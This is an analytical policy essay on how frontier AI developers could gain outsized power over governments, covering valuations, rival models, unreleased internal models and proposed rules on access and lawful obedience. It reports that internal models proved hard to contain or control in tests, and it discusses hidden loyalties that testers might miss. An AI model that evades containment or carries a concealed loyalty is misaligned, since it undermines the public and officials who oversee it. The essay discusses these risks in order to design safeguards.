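Stock market valuations are a poor measure of this power. Anthropic went public on November 19, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. The companies cannot spend these sums, which reflect what investors would pay for their shares. Anthropic's base offering sold about $81 billion of stock, which is what the federal government spends in four days. The share price also depends on investors expecting the government to let the company keep selling its products.

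### How close the developers are now

As of December 2026, no developer has a long lead in the models it sells. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. A government that lost access to one model could switch to the other if it had prepared to.

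Cheap models with downloadable weights offer another fallback. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models of this kind, The Record reported. But these models could fall far behind too. If research sped up tenfold at the leading developer first, a model that is six months behind could end up trailing by what would have been 60 months of progress at the old pace.

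American policy weakens this fallback. Washington restricts China's access to chips for security reasons, which slows the Chinese labs that release many of these models. The controls may keep dangerous abilities from a rival state, but they also make American customers more dependent on American developers.

Research may never speed up that much. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "not much" among the possible consequences of AGI (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can). In that case, bottlenecks would slow progress, competitors would soon catch up, and governments would have time to adapt. A lead of a few months would stay small, and a government could rely on ordinary measures such as enforcing antitrust law and buying from a second supplier.

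### Models that stay inside the company

Tests of public models do not show how capable developers' internal models are. On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest ones can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

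This would produce Cotra's second case even if the company's motive were safety and nobody there wanted power. The developer would be the only one using its best AI, including for research on the next model, and its lead could grow without showing in its public products. Keeping a model internal would not necessarily make it safe, as Anthropic told Axios and as the Medicare breach showed.

There is some evidence that the companies' internal models are also close in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in encryption, so neither was the only one able to do so. But two discoveries in one field cannot show that the companies are equally good at everything. Both companies also reported their discoveries, and a company that planned to use one against its government would not have done so.

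### Two remedies and their problems

One way to prevent a single company from dominating would be to keep several at the same level. Cotra doubts that this would work, because it would be hard to arrange and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

- Developers would have to let anyone buy any model that they use internally.
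- Developers would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to keep the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise.

The first rule would formally end exclusive access, but a developer could still set a price that hardly anyone could pay or keep most of its computing power for itself, so the rule would need to limit both. It could also force developers to release dangerous models, a fear that led to both Anthropic's limits on Mythos and the Commerce Department's June order. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their best systems with multiple stakeholders, which could be a compromise if those included courts, legislators and independent testers as well as the president's staff.

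The second rule would also guard against an alliance between a president and a company, because the AI would refuse unlawful orders from either. But the law is often still unclear at the time someone has to act. The Pentagon and Anthropic needed months in court to find out whether the two designations were lawful, and each won one of the cases. A president with a loyal legislature could also change the law before giving the order.

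Someone outside the company would have to check compliance with both rules, as Cotra acknowledges. Inspectors could find an undeclared model by looking at how a developer uses its computing power. A hidden loyalty would be much harder to find, because it might appear only in circumstances that no tester thought to try. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control them all. This works only while the other suppliers' models are good enough to use.

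The checks would have to start before research speeds up. At ten times the old pace, a developer would make 300 days' worth of progress during a 30-day review, the longest requested in President Trump's June executive order. Officials also would not review a model that the developer never planned to release.
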